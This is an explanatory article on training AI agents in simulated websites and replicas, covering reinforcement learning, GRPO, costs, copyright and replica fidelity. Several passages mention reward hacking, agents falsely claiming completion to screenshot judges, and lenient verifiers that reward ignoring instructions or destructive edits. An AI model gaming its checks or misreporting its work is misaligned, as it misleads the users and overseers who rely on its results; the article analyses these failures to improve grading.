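# Training AI agents in simulated digital environments before they act on real accounts

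## Agents, environments and what "real" means for software

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by acting in software, such as by clicking, typing or calling a program's interface. People use agents to book travel, shop, answer email and edit files. Much of this work happens in personal accounts, where a wrong click can spend money or send a message the user can't take back. Developers therefore train agents largely in simulated environments, which are working imitations or private copies of websites and applications, before the agents act for real users.

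Robotics engineers already train controllers in physics simulators and then have to deal with the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a controller moves to the physical world. Many developers expect less trouble with software because a website is already code, so a good enough copy should work as well as the original. Researchers disagree about how far that expectation holds.

### How an agent learns from a task

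Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe how it usually works. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, then makes an attempt. A grader, often called a verifier, scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring strategies more likely.

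One attempt at a task is called an episode. At each step, the agent receives an observation, typically a screenshot and the page's address, and chooses an action. The action changes the state of the environment, and the agent receives a new observation. At the end of the episode, the verifier's verdict is converted into a number called the reward. A reset then returns the environment to its starting state so the same task can begin again.

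Resets matter because several common training methods compare attempts at the same task, and those attempts need the same starting point. An agent that cancelled a booking on its first attempt cannot practise cancelling it again until a reset restores the booking. When some attempts succeed and others fail, these methods reinforce what the successful ones did. Barber and Denain note that the comparison provides no information if every attempt earns the same score.

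Researchers write this loop as a Markov decision process. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, give the standard form, which has four main parts:

- *S*, the set of states the environment can be in
- *A*, the set of actions open to the agent
- *T*(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′
- *R*, the rule that assigns rewards

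The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to less than 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so the total for an episode is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and the goal of training is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total. "Markov" means that the odds of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

A web agent sees only part of the state, so *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), an Apple project, adds a set of observations and describes the process as *partially observable*. It uses the browser's state, while *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, locates the state in the application's database. Using the database makes grading more reliable because a grader can check whether it contains the change. A judge that works from screenshots can accept an agent's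 confident claim to have finished something that never took effect.

### A duplicate hotel booking

A user might ask an agent to "cancel the duplicate hotel booking in my account" when the account holds two reservations at the same Lisbon hotel for the same nights and one in Porto a month later. The database stores these as three active records, alongside the user's cards, messages and settings. The agent starts with only the request and a screenshot of the home page.

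*WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides 153 website replicas, including Booking and Airbnb, and gives agents 13 ordinary browser tools, such as clicking a point on the screen, typing, scrolling, going back, switching tabs and ending the episode with a reply to the user. A competent agent would open the list of trips, compare the dates and cancellation terms of both Lisbon reservations, press "Cancel" on one, confirm, and return to the list to check that the cancellation worked. Of these steps, only the confirmation changes the bookings.

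The hotel request succeeds if one Lisbon booking is cancelled and the other two reservations are intact. Verifiers differ in how they treat the second condition. The verifiers in *WebHarbor* compare the database before and after the episode and reject changes to unrelated records. The verifier of Pandya and colleagues checks for the required change and allows others, so an agent that stars an email while marking it as read is not penalized. Applied literally to the hotel request, this more tolerant rule would reward an agent that cancelled both Lisbon bookings, unless the task's reference answer also named the booking that had to be kept.

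Even a strict comparison of databases can miss an agent's failure to ask a necessary question. If one Lisbon booking is refundable and the other is not, the user may care which one the agent cancels, and a careful agent would ask. *WebHarbor*'s task-writing instructions call for at least two cases per site in which the account holds several plausible items and the agent must request clarification. *RL Environments and Simulators*, AI Engineer's reference guide for developers, cites the benchmark τ-bench, whose final-state reward can pass an episode that lacks a necessary confirmation. To catch such an omission, a verifier has to examine the sequence of actions as well as the result.

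### From the live site to an invented one

Developers can set the hotel task in several kinds of environment. *TimeWarp* (2026) divides web environments into simulated and live, but simulated environments vary widely. The table lists five kinds of environment in order of their distance from the real service.

| Environment | What follows a click on "Cancel" | What is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Live site | The company's servers cancel the booking | Everything, including the hotel and the refund |
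| Same program in a container | The original code runs on a private machine | The code, though usually not the data or the other users |
| Stored copies of real pages | A recorded response appears, if one exists | The look and content of the recorded pages |
| Replica | Newly written code changes a private database | The change to stored data, and sometimes public data such as listings |
| Invented environment | A made-up site or a language model produces the next screen | General conventions of software, such as menus and forms |

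Agents can train on live sites for some tasks. *WebGym* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise an agent's success rate on the paper's own test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. The method is a poor fit for the hotel request because every attempt would change a real account, and nothing would undo the change before the next attempt.

A container is a sealed package containing a program and what it needs to run. When an agent trains on software in a container, the original program determines the result of each action, including results the trainers didn't anticipate. AI Engineer cautions that the chosen data and connected services still differ from those in production. A hotel company could train an agent this way on its own booking system, but an outsider normally couldn't, because the code is on the company's servers.

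Stored copies preserve the appearance of real websites. Kar and colleagues record the traffic between a browser and a site, strip out details that change on every visit, such as timestamps, and replay the responses offline. They kept about 15,600 of these environments after checking that an agent could solve the tasks in them. Replay fails when an agent takes an action that the recording does not contain. If the original visitor looked at a reservation and left, the recording has no response to "Cancel", and showing another stored page would not simulate a cancellation. For tasks that change saved data, Kar and colleagues use generated sites.

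A replica does respond to new actions, because it has its own code and database. EchoStay, the lodging marketplace in *Echoverse*, holds about 5,400 bookings in a database of 23 tables, and its listings come from a public collection of Airbnb data. An agent that cancels a booking there changes a stored record, but the cancellation deadline, the fee and the error messages are only as accurate as the replica's builders made them. Designers may also leave some parts out deliberately. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) excludes payment flows from the interface that its verifiers use to inspect a replica. A verifier with that limit could confirm the cancellation but not the refund.

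Invented environments don't copy a particular site. Kar and colleagues generate sites for anything from banking to yoga studios, with no server behind them; the browser stores what the agent enters. *DynaWeb* (2026) replaces the site with a model trained to predict the next page from the current page and the agent's action. The agent practises on these predictions, mixed with recordings of real expert sessions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also uses a language model as the environment, and reports that the simulation degrades without a sufficiently detailed starting state. In the hotel case, a model without a list of the three reservations could easily produce a fourth.

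Some of these methods were in use by 2017, when World of Bits replayed cached web traffic to make offline approximations of websites for simple tasks. WebArena (2023) supplied working, self-hosted sites that could be reset, checked the outcomes of agents' actions, and became a standard test for web agents.

### Running a program and imitating one

The container and the replica differ more than their places in the table suggest. When a developer runs the original program, the rule *T* that turns actions into new states is largely the real one. The remaining differences come from what surrounds the program: its data, its load, the services it connects to and the people who use it. When a developer imitates the program, *T* is a reconstruction, which may be excellent on tested paths and wrong on others. More work on the replica reduces these errors but does not turn it into the original program.

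Coding agents are the easiest case because nothing important in their environment has to be imitated. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a code repository at a fixed point in its history, with a bug that makes some tests fail. The environment provides an operating system and programming tools, and the grader runs the tests. A programmer fixing the same bug would work on the same files with the same kind of tools. Mathematics and coding were the first domains in which labs trained this way. The reward can still fail to capture the real aim, since some solutions that pass the tests are better engineered than others.

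A simulator's purpose also affects what it has to get right. Nan Jiang, a reinforcement-learning researcher at the University of Illinois, recalls proposing a simulator for a wireless network and a collaborator objecting that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a huge project in itself. They had different kinds of simulator in mind, which *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Jiang, 2025) names. A "digital twin" is a close replica in which developers train the policy they will deploy. A "vibe simulator" is a rough sandbox for testing how to collect data, which algorithm to run and how to evaluate the result. Developers discard the policy trained in this sandbox and train the final one on data from the real system.

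Which conveniences are acceptable in a simulation depends on its purpose. Developers can reset a digital twin as often as they like, because it is meant to free them from the limits of the real system. A vibe simulator has to reproduce those limits, or developers will approve a method that cannot work outside it.

Most of the environments described above serve the same purpose as a digital twin, since the model trained in them later acts on live sites. Their accuracy is much less certain. Jiang warns that accurate simulators may be infeasible where human psychology matters, and this applies to software too. For example, a developer can copy a hotel's contact form but cannot reproduce how the clerk will respond to a message.

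### The assumption

The belief behind simulated training can now take a precise form: *an agent trained in environment A will do as well, and as safely, in real system B*. Liu and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ is the policy's score in simulation and ψᵣ its score on the same measure in the real system. If an agent cancels the right booking in 90% of episodes on a replica and 70% on the live site, the gap is 20 percentage points. The assumption is that the gap is close to zero. That alone does not make an agent good, since one that fails everywhere has no gap either.

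The claim that an agent performs as well on a live site as on a replica needs a different measure from the claim that it acts as safely. An agent could succeed equally often on both and still be more dangerous on the live site, if it fails on the replica by giving up but fails on the live site by cancelling the wrong trip.

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four sources, and the hotel request could run into any of them:

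- **Observation.** The live page may contain things that training left out, or the user may write in another language. In one test that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5's error rate when calling software tools rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones. A typical mistake was to copy the user's words into fields that required English.
- **Action.** The real service may offer several similar controls where the simulation had one, or carry out a click late.
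- **Transition.** The request may time out, or the login may expire halfway through. Mishra (2026), in *From RL to IRL*, a talk from Amazon's AGI Lab, describes an agent that can submit an expense in a sandbox yet mishandle an expired session.
- **Reward.** The verifier may count a cancelled record as success while the user is also thinking about the fee.

Different judgements about these gaps lead to four views of the assumption. The first is that a faithful replica can stand in for the real site. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap is much smaller than in robotics when the replica reproduces the site's functions and changes of state. The second is that an invented environment is enough to teach the skill. Its supporters can cite *Qwen-AgentWorld*, in which agents trained in fictional worlds and then improved at real search tasks. The third is that training has to finish on live sites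 because copies lose too much of the real web, a concern Yue raises about synthetic clones in *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use*. The fourth is that an agent on a real account needs limits that no training can supply, such as a required approval before it cancels anything.

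## What simulation buys in training data and safety

The four views differ over how an agent should finish its training and what limits it needs afterwards. They share the premise that mass trial and error on live sites is mostly impossible, since an agent may need tens of thousands of attempts, many of them bad.

### Why live sites make poor practice grounds

The most immediate obstacle to training agents on a real website is that its owner can block them. Div Garg, whose startup AGI builds replicas of well-known websites, wants thousands of agents exploring a site at once. "If you do that on a real website, you will get blocked," Garg says in *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents*, a late-2025 New York Times article that Malaysia's The Star republished. Sites such as Amazon and Airbnb often bar bots, especially those that repeat the same task, as agents do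 in reinforcement learning.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that labs such as the developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments at once. The operators of a booking site could reasonably mistake 10,000 simultaneous automated visitors for an attack.

Some site owners might block even slower, more polite agents for commercial reasons. Amazon blocks OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and Kourabi and Patel point out that shoppers who send an agent never see the site's advertising. Amazon has also sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a tool that automates shopping on its site. Other agents may get in by agreement. In January 2026 OpenAI was negotiating with Amazon for access, and Barber and Denain list partnerships between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. Google already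 owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it doesn't need to build imitations of them.

Even with permission, a developer would have no way to reset a live site, since nothing restores the cancelled booking. The developer could open a new account for every attempt, each with two reservations in Lisbon and one in Porto, but 64 attempts would require 192 real reservations, each holding a room that a guest might want. Prices and availability would also change between attempts. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that the site itself may change too, and that a sequence of clicks that was correct yesterday can become a misleading example after an overnight redesign.

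A developer outside the company that runs a site cannot query its database, so they have to check the agent's result from what the page displays. Some outcomes, such as a refund, arrive days after the episode ends, which is too late for training that requires an immediate score.

Developers still train on live sites for some tasks, as the WebGym project did. For tasks that change an account, simulation is usually the only way to get enough attempts.

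### Sixty-four attempts at one task

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used version of the training methods that compare attempts at the same task. Once the verifier has scored a group of attempts, the training program calculates an "advantage" for every attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When every attempt earns the same reward, rᵢ − m is zero for all of them, so the group provides no training signal.

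Suppose an agent succeeds at the hotel task 3% of the time, and each success earns 1 and each failure 0. In a group of 64 attempts:

- The expected number of successes is 64 × 0.03, or about two.
- The chance of no success at all is 0.97⁶⁴, or about 14%.

So roughly one group in seven is wasted. In a group with exactly two successes, each success has an advantage of about +5.6 and each of the 62 failures about −0.18, so training strongly reinforces the successes and slightly discourages each failure.

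At a 3% pass rate, the chance of seeing no success is 78% in a group of eight attempts and 2% in a group of 128. Harder tasks therefore need more attempts, and a site that allowed only a handful of visits would be of little use. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

Amazon AGI Lab aims much higher, concentrating on tasks that its agent currently completes about 30–70% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a 3% task is barely usable, whereas 64 attempts at a 50% task will almost certainly include plenty of successes and failures to compare. One suggestion in Barber and Denain's interviews was to drop a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%. Tasks at 0% can be worth keeping, since some become learnable as the agent improves, but a zero can also mean that the task is impossible, which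 developers can rule out by having a person solve it without seeing the answer.

This arithmetic assumes that every attempt starts from the same state. If half of them began after the duplicate booking had disappeared, those would fail whatever the agent did. GRPO would then penalize sensible actions in those attempts, such as opening the list of trips, along with foolish ones.

Other methods rely less on repeated attempts. Some reinforcement-learning methods train a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go, though they still use many episodes. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate recorded examples, and Barber and Denain note that a single good example can be enough. This makes supervised fine-tuning practical where good attempts are easy to produce but hard to grade reliably. Developers can also save successful episodes from simulated environments and use them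 as examples. According to Kourabi and Patel, labs keep the logs of earlier runs and use them in other stages of training, so one environment can supply data for several models.

### What a simulated site costs

Most price figures come from people who buy or sell environments. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment startups and AI labs. Kourabi and Patel reported that a website replica costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these for ChatGPT Agent. A high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, can cost about $300,000. Each task, which consists of an instruction and a way to grade the result, usually costs between $200 and $2,000.

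*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that computing power adds $2,400 per task. It assumes that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) at $15 per million. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400.

That was an August 2025 forecast for about a year ahead. Attempts at the time averaged around 100,000 tokens, which would put the five-run total at $480. The three took the $15 from the public price of xAI's Grok 4 model, reasoning that a lab could otherwise have sold the same computing power to customers. A lab's direct costs are probably lower. All three work at Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, and they concluded that labs should spend more on each task.

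Even as a rough guide, the numbers show where the money goes. Barber and Denain say that one replica can support hundreds of tasks. For a simple replica with 200 of them, the bill would look like this:

| Item | Price | Cost for 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Website replica | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Tasks and grading | $200–$2,000 per task | $40,000–$400,000 |
| Computing power | $2,400 per task | $480,000 |
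| **Total** | | **$540,000–$900,000** |

This would pay for 64,000 episodes, at roughly $8 to $14 each. The replica accounts for less than 4% of the total. Replacing it with a $300,000 version would raise the total by only about 30–50%, which looks reasonable if the agent learns the wrong things from the cheap version, as apparently happens with many cheap replicas. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that builders have an AI model write the site and barely check it. Interviewees worried even more about reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task as intended.

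Total spending on environments is large but still well below spending on computing. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while projections put OpenAI's research computing at around $19 billion for 2026. Labs also pay more for secrecy, with an exclusive environment costing about four to five times as much as one that the seller can offer to competitors.

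Investors were still funding companies that build simulated environments in late 2026. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), published on October 1, reported on a startup that simulates financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that four of the top five closed-source US labs were paying customers and that annualized revenue had passed the mid-eight figures. Deeptune, a competitor, had raised $43 million in March and agreed in July to be acquired by Mercor, which supplies expert labour and training data. Scale AI, another data company, wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments.

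Wu estimates that the company's environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training the best models. This qualifies Kourabi and Patel's description of website replicas as one-time purchases that labs reuse for later models. A replica may remain usable, but someone has to write harder tasks for it as agents master the old ones. Halluminate looks for harder tasks by testing current models. In August it gave seven models 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, and the best average score was 51%. The models left out required changes or relied on information that later documents had replaced.

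### Mistakes that reach nobody

Simulation also protects people from the agent while it learns. An agent learns by trial and error, and early on most of what it tries is wrong. The 62 failures in the GRPO example are necessary because the agent learns from how the successes differ from them. On a live account, some of those failures would cancel the Porto trip or send the hotel a confused message. Amazon AGI Lab says an untrained agent on the open web might, for example, delete data or buy $5,000 items.

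An agent's mistakes on a replica change only a private database, which can be reset, so no stranger receives an email and no bank charges a card. This is a selling point for Plato, a startup that recreates the software and tasks of office jobs. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents can practise there without touching real money or records. A user might accept some risk to their own account, but replicas also protect people who never agreed to take part, such as a hotel clerk who would otherwise have to deal with 64 contradictory messages.

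A simulated account also lets developers leave dangerous buttons enabled. On a real account, a cautious developer would disable "Confirm cancellation", so the agent would never learn what happens after pressing it or when not to press it. In a replica, the agent can press the button repeatedly without affecting a real account. This protection depends on isolating the replica from real systems. If its "Send" button connects to a real mail server, the agent will send real messages.

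Training in a simulated environment keeps an agent's mistakes from harming real users, but this protection ends when the agent is released. Suppose a trained agent cancels the wrong booking once in every 1,000 attempts. If users send it 100,000 cancellation requests, it will cancel about 100 bookings they wanted to keep, even if it performs as well on the live site as it did in training. Practice may have reduced the error rate, and a verifier that penalizes harmful side effects may have reduced it further, but showing this requires separate evidence about the agent's behaviour.

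### Amazon's gyms

Amazon's descriptions of its training show how easily the two kinds of safety can be confused. Its AGI Lab trains agents in simulated environments it calls gyms, which cover thousands of tasks in dozens of types of application. Amazon Science's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* explains that many gyms isolate one small skill and then make it difficult. In a calendar exercise, the date picker may shift or redraw itself mid-click, and the agent has to enter the right date exactly once. In a drop-down exercise, the page displays a new choice before the server has accepted it, so the agent has to learn to check that the choice went through. Longer exercises add windows that load out of order and servers that sometimes return errors.

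The verifiers are strict. An agent told to send an email, for example, succeeds only if the database contains exactly one new email and no unrelated record has changed. Amazon AGI Lab adds that agents need to be able to leave the expected route. If the buttons outside it do nothing, the agent learns only that route and fails as soon as a real site behaves differently. The gyms also have to be reliable software, because if the training program records a page crash as the agent's failure, the agent learns the wrong thing.

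Strict grading can make learning less efficient. Amazon Science describes a reward that the agent earns only if it makes exactly the permitted changes. Amazon AGI Lab recommends partial credit for milestones where a verifier can award it, since web tasks can run to hundreds of steps and full successes may be rare. With partial credit, GRPO can still compare attempts when all 64 fail. But the agent can also collect reward without finishing the task, so the milestones need as much care as the final check.

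Amazon Science goes further, claiming that an agent can "operate safely in production", meaning in live use, once it has satisfied these verifiers thousands of times under changing conditions. The company is describing its own work, and it gives no error rates from live services to show that success in the gym carries over to real accounts. The exercises plausibly make agents better at handling awkward software, but cancelling the right booking for a real customer also depends on other things, including whether the agent asks when the request is unclear.

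Others at Amazon are more guarded. Mishra, from the same lab, argues that reliable computer use takes recovery policies and a protective harness (the software that surrounds a model and controls its actions) as well as realistic training. *We may be flying blind* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anoop Deoras, a director of applied science at Amazon Web Services, is concerned about companies that deploy agents without proper guardrails.

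### The copyright question

Copying a website so that agents can practise on it may infringe the owner's copyright. In the summer of 2025, lawyers at United Airlines found a near-perfect replica of the company's site, with its name, logo and menus for booking flights, hotels and cars. They sent a takedown notice alleging copyright infringement. Garg, whose startup had built the replica, renamed it "Fly Unified" and removed the logo. The startup's other replicas have names such as Omnizon and Staynb.

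Garg told the New York Times that further legal action was not a worry after these changes. But Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, said training on such replicas could violate the copyrights of companies like United, though courts may eventually rule it legal. The builders would probably argue fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

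The most important later ruling came in September 2026, when a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, an AI startup that had trained a search engine on summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that ROSS's use was not fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

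The reasoning leaves replica builders some room to argue fair use. ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose, whereas Fly Unified does not sell flights. Trial courts have also ruled more favourably for developers of general-purpose models. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, lists *Bartz v. Anthropic* as finding that training a language model was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the court also ruled for the developer, but it considered such training usually not to be fair use and attributed the result to how the plaintiffs' lawyers had argued the case. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) sees a consensus forming that general-purpose training is "highly transformative", which favours fair use, but sharp disagreement on other issues.

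Replica builders might also rely on older software cases. In disputes involving the game companies Sega and Sony, courts allowed developers to copy programs as a step towards making new products. ROSS relied on these cases and lost. According to the legal news service MLex, one of the appeal judges observed at the hearing that the cases concerned reverse engineering of computer code. The law firm Jenner & Block, writing about the earlier trial-court decision, explains that the cases covered copying needed to make one product work with another. An agent has to work with United's real site, so a replica builder could make this argument more convincingly than ROSS did. But the builder sells the imitation itself, and United could say that it would have charged for a licensed version.

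None of these decisions concerns a replica website, and no court appears to have ruled on one. Builders can lower their legal risk by changing names, images and page designs, but every change makes the replica look less like the site the agent will eventually use. Rearranging the booking form could affect an agent looking for a flight much more than removing a logo, which probably makes little difference.

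## First view: a faithful replica can stand in for the real site

The case for replicas starts from the fact that a website is software, so another program can in principle do everything it does. That program doesn't need the same code, as long as it responds in the same way. A robot simulator, by contrast, has to approximate friction, soft materials and worn motors, because the physical world has no source code to copy.

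An agent also interacts with the site only by receiving screens and sending back clicks and keystrokes. Suppose the replica opens on the same screen as the real site and, after any series of actions, shows each possible next screen with the same probability. The agent then chooses its first action in the same way on both sites, sees the next screen with the same probabilities, and so on until the episode ends. Nothing it perceives could reveal which site it is using. If the score depends only on what the agent saw and did, then in the notation introduced earlier, G(π) = 0 for every policy π.

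Chae and colleagues hold that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than in robotics. To test this, they treated WebArena's self-hosted sites as the real services and trained agents only on clones of them. The agents improved from one round of training to the next in all three categories of site. They gained more than agents trained with PAE, an earlier method that relies on real websites and has a model judge the attempts. Chae and colleagues credit the difference to better grading. If they are right, a replica would be better for training than the original.

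People who sell replicas are more ambitious. According to The Star's article, Div Garg's copy of the United Airlines site is based on the expectation that an agent that learns to use the copy can use the real site too. Robert Farlow, whose startup Plato recreates office software, says that with copies of all the software people use, developers could train AI to do whole jobs "even better than a human".

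### How VeriEnv copies a site

In their system, VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues give a coding agent (Cursor's command-line tool, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2) screenshots of a real website. The agent describes the screenshots in writing, then writes the application code and fills a database with made-up but supposedly realistic records. They tell it to build a site of "full production quality", not a mock-up. It also writes scripts that start and reset the site.

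The coding agent also produces a query kit, a set of Python functions that can search the site's data or carry out operations without going through the screen. The kit is for the programs that create and grade tasks, and the agent in training never gets access to it.

Next, the coding agent opens its own site in an automated browser, writes reports on the bugs it finds and fixes them. On a clone of the CVS pharmacy website, it found that the home page lacked several sections visible in the screenshots and that a page about home Covid tests was much too short. The site also failed to keep users logged in, so the orders page kept prompting them to sign in again. The agent later repaired this fault, which no screenshot would show.

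A language model then writes about 50 tasks for each site, each with a program that checks whether the task is possible and what the right answer is. The agent in training attempts the tasks, and Chae and colleagues fine-tune it on the attempts that pass, which is simpler than the group comparisons of GRPO. They leave full reinforcement learning on these sites to future work. The small models they trained this way also improved on live sites.

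### The cheapest apartment in Columbus

In one task on the clone of Apartments.com, the agent must sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price, from lowest to highest, and report the first listing's name and minimum monthly rent. A competent agent would search for Columbus, choose the sort order, read the top listing and reply.

The checking program for this task is a few lines long. It uses the query kit to request Columbus listings in ascending order of price, keeps the first one, and returns its name and lowest rent. If the program fails, the task is probably impossible on this site. Otherwise, its output is the answer key. In Chae and colleagues' example, the key is "Reed-Hill Apartments", and the verifier passes a final answer that contains that name.

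The same paper lists this task a second time with a different answer, The Charles at Bexley at $2,938 a month. A reset that filled the database with new random data would explain the change, and such resets caused the most common errors that human raters found in the verifiers. After a reset, a verifier that still had Reed-Hill as the answer would reject the correct one. Rerunning the checking program solves this because it looks up the apartment that is now cheapest.

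An outdated answer key mostly wastes attempts, because VeriEnv trains only on the ones that pass. A lenient key can do more harm, because a verifier that only checks for the right name would also pass an agent that listed every apartment on the page, and training would then reinforce that behavior.

The answer keys for other tasks show how odd the made-up data can be. On the clone of the recipe site Epicurious, a gluten-free cinnamon crumb cake counts as Korean. On the clone of the games site IGN, the first item on the deals page is "Outside goal official defense". An agent can still learn to sort a list or open a menu on these clones, but it will find it harder to learn to spot errors, such as a duplicate hotel booking, when so many records look wrong.

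### What the quality figures measure

Cloning a site, debugging it and writing its tasks cost $3.60 and took 83.5 minutes on average, whereas a commercial replica costs about $20,000. Of 136 candidate sites, 39 failed, most often because the coding agent left out a startup script or produced no usable tasks. Even if each failure cost as much as a success, the price per usable site would be about $5. The paper's overall statistics give a higher count of 149 sites, with 7,400 tasks.

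Chae and colleagues asked four graduate students with a computer science background to inspect 30 samples, two people to each sample. They reported:

| What the raters checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Site features, overall | 90% worked |
| Navigation and forms | 100% worked |
| Login | 95% worked |
| Signup | 94% worked |
| Filters | 88% worked |
| Search | 81% worked |
| Appearance | 4.7 out of 5 |
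| Task possible as described | 90% |
| Verifier correct | 76% |

The 90% figure measures whether the clone's features work, not whether they work like the original's. Raters marked a feature as correct if it behaved as expected without errors, and the procedure did not have them try the same feature on the real site. If the real Apartments.com placed paid listings above the sorted results, a clone without them would still pass, and an agent trained on it would then report the wrong apartment on the live site.

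Verifiers were wrong about a quarter of the time, a high error rate for the part of the system that decides what the agent learns. Chae and colleagues reply that their verifiers follow fixed rules, so people can find and correct the errors, while a language model acting as judge adds its own uncertainty. But rules are not always more accurate. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, used 112 tasks on replicas such as Omnizon, which imitates Amazon. It used a language model as the judge because the model was more accurate than the hard-coded checker.

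*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also reports an outside test of five VeriEnv sites. The researchers disconnected the sites from the internet and tried 33 planned interactions, of which 21 (64%) passed. The Apartments.com clone passed four of six. The researchers have a competing system, whose versions of the five sites passed 29, and a clone that relies on an outside service can fail when disconnected. Even so, the 64% pass rate is well below the 90% that Chae and colleagues' raters found.

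### CUA-Gym and the two-sided test

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods on a larger scale in *CUA-Gym*. The project page lists 32,122 tasks, ten more than the paper, in 110 environments. Sixteen of these are desktop programs such as LibreOffice, and the other 94 are imitations of web applications, including Gmail, Slack, Booking.com and Shopify. The researchers drew on a US government database of occupations and Anthropic's figures for software use to choose what to imitate.

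Three coding agents build each imitation. One researches the real product and writes a specification, another writes the code, and a third operates every control in a browser and compares the results with the specification. They repeat the cycle until the third agent finds no more discrepancies.

Each web application lets the trainer set, read and reset its entire state through one interface. The same Gmail replica can therefore start one task with an empty inbox and another with 81 emails, without new code. A verifier can compare an episode's starting and final states to identify exactly what changed. Each attempt runs in its own session, so many agents can use the application at once without seeing each other's changes.

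One agent, the Generator, writes one script that creates the starting state and another that creates the state a successful attempt should reach. A different agent, the Discriminator, writes the verifier. It can read the task and inspect both states, but an "information barrier" keeps it from seeing the Generator's scripts. Without the barrier, the verifier could check whether the agent being tested had repeated the script's steps instead of whether it had done what the user wanted.

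A task gets through this stage only if five conditions hold:

1. The script for the starting state runs without errors.
2. The script for the successful state runs without errors.
3. The verifier gives the successful state a score of 1.
4. The verifier gives the starting state a score of 0.
5. The verifier contains none of a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points because a file exists without checking its contents.

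The two agents get up to five rounds to meet these conditions. A panel of language models then votes on the remaining tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts them to expose any that are impossible or trivial. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks, and the attempts removed another 1,278.

### A shop with four products

Wang presents a complete example in a set of slides. An imitation of Shopify's admin pages contains four products from four vendors. The user wants everything from BasicWear and HomeGoods moved to a vendor named UnifiedBrands, with a sentence about the new brand at the end of each description. The user adds, "Don't touch products from other vendors." Those products are a leather wallet and a pair of running shoes.

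The verifier awards 0.25 points for each correct change of vendor and 0.20 for each correct description. The last 0.10 depends on leaving the wallet and the shoes alone. An agent that does nothing gets zero. The successful attempt in the slides took 19 steps and scored 1.

The points rank imperfect attempts oddly. An agent that moved all four products to UnifiedBrands and wrote both descriptions would score 0.90, despite ignoring an explicit instruction. An agent that moved only the right two products and then ran out of time would score 0.60. Training that compares attempts within a group would favour the first agent, although many shop owners would prefer the unfinished job. The last check covers only the vendors and descriptions of the wallet and the shoes, so the agent could change their prices or delete an order without losing a point.

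These weaknesses are in the grading, so the same verifier would have them even on a perfect copy of Shopify. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that a check of the final state cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence with the same result. An agent could delete a product and recreate it with the same details, and the verifier would not detect it. In a real shop, customers might have found the product missing in the meantime.

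Training on CUA-Gym improved two of Alibaba's Qwen models. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks, the smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, a test of web tasks, the gains were 3.7 and 2.0 percentage points. CUA-Gym uses actual programs for its desktop tasks and imitations for its web tasks, so the larger desktop gains may mean that models learn more from real programs than from imitations. An equally plausible explanation is that the desktop training environment closely resembled the desktop test, while the WebArena sites were new to the models.

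### What a builder cannot see

The argument from matching screens holds up well if the replica runs the same code as the original. *WebArena* (2023) comes close to this, since it uses open-source software that underlies many working sites and fills it with data from real ones. But for most commercial sites, the builder has no access to the code. The argument requires the replica to show the right screen after *any* series of actions, and the builder has seen the results of only some.

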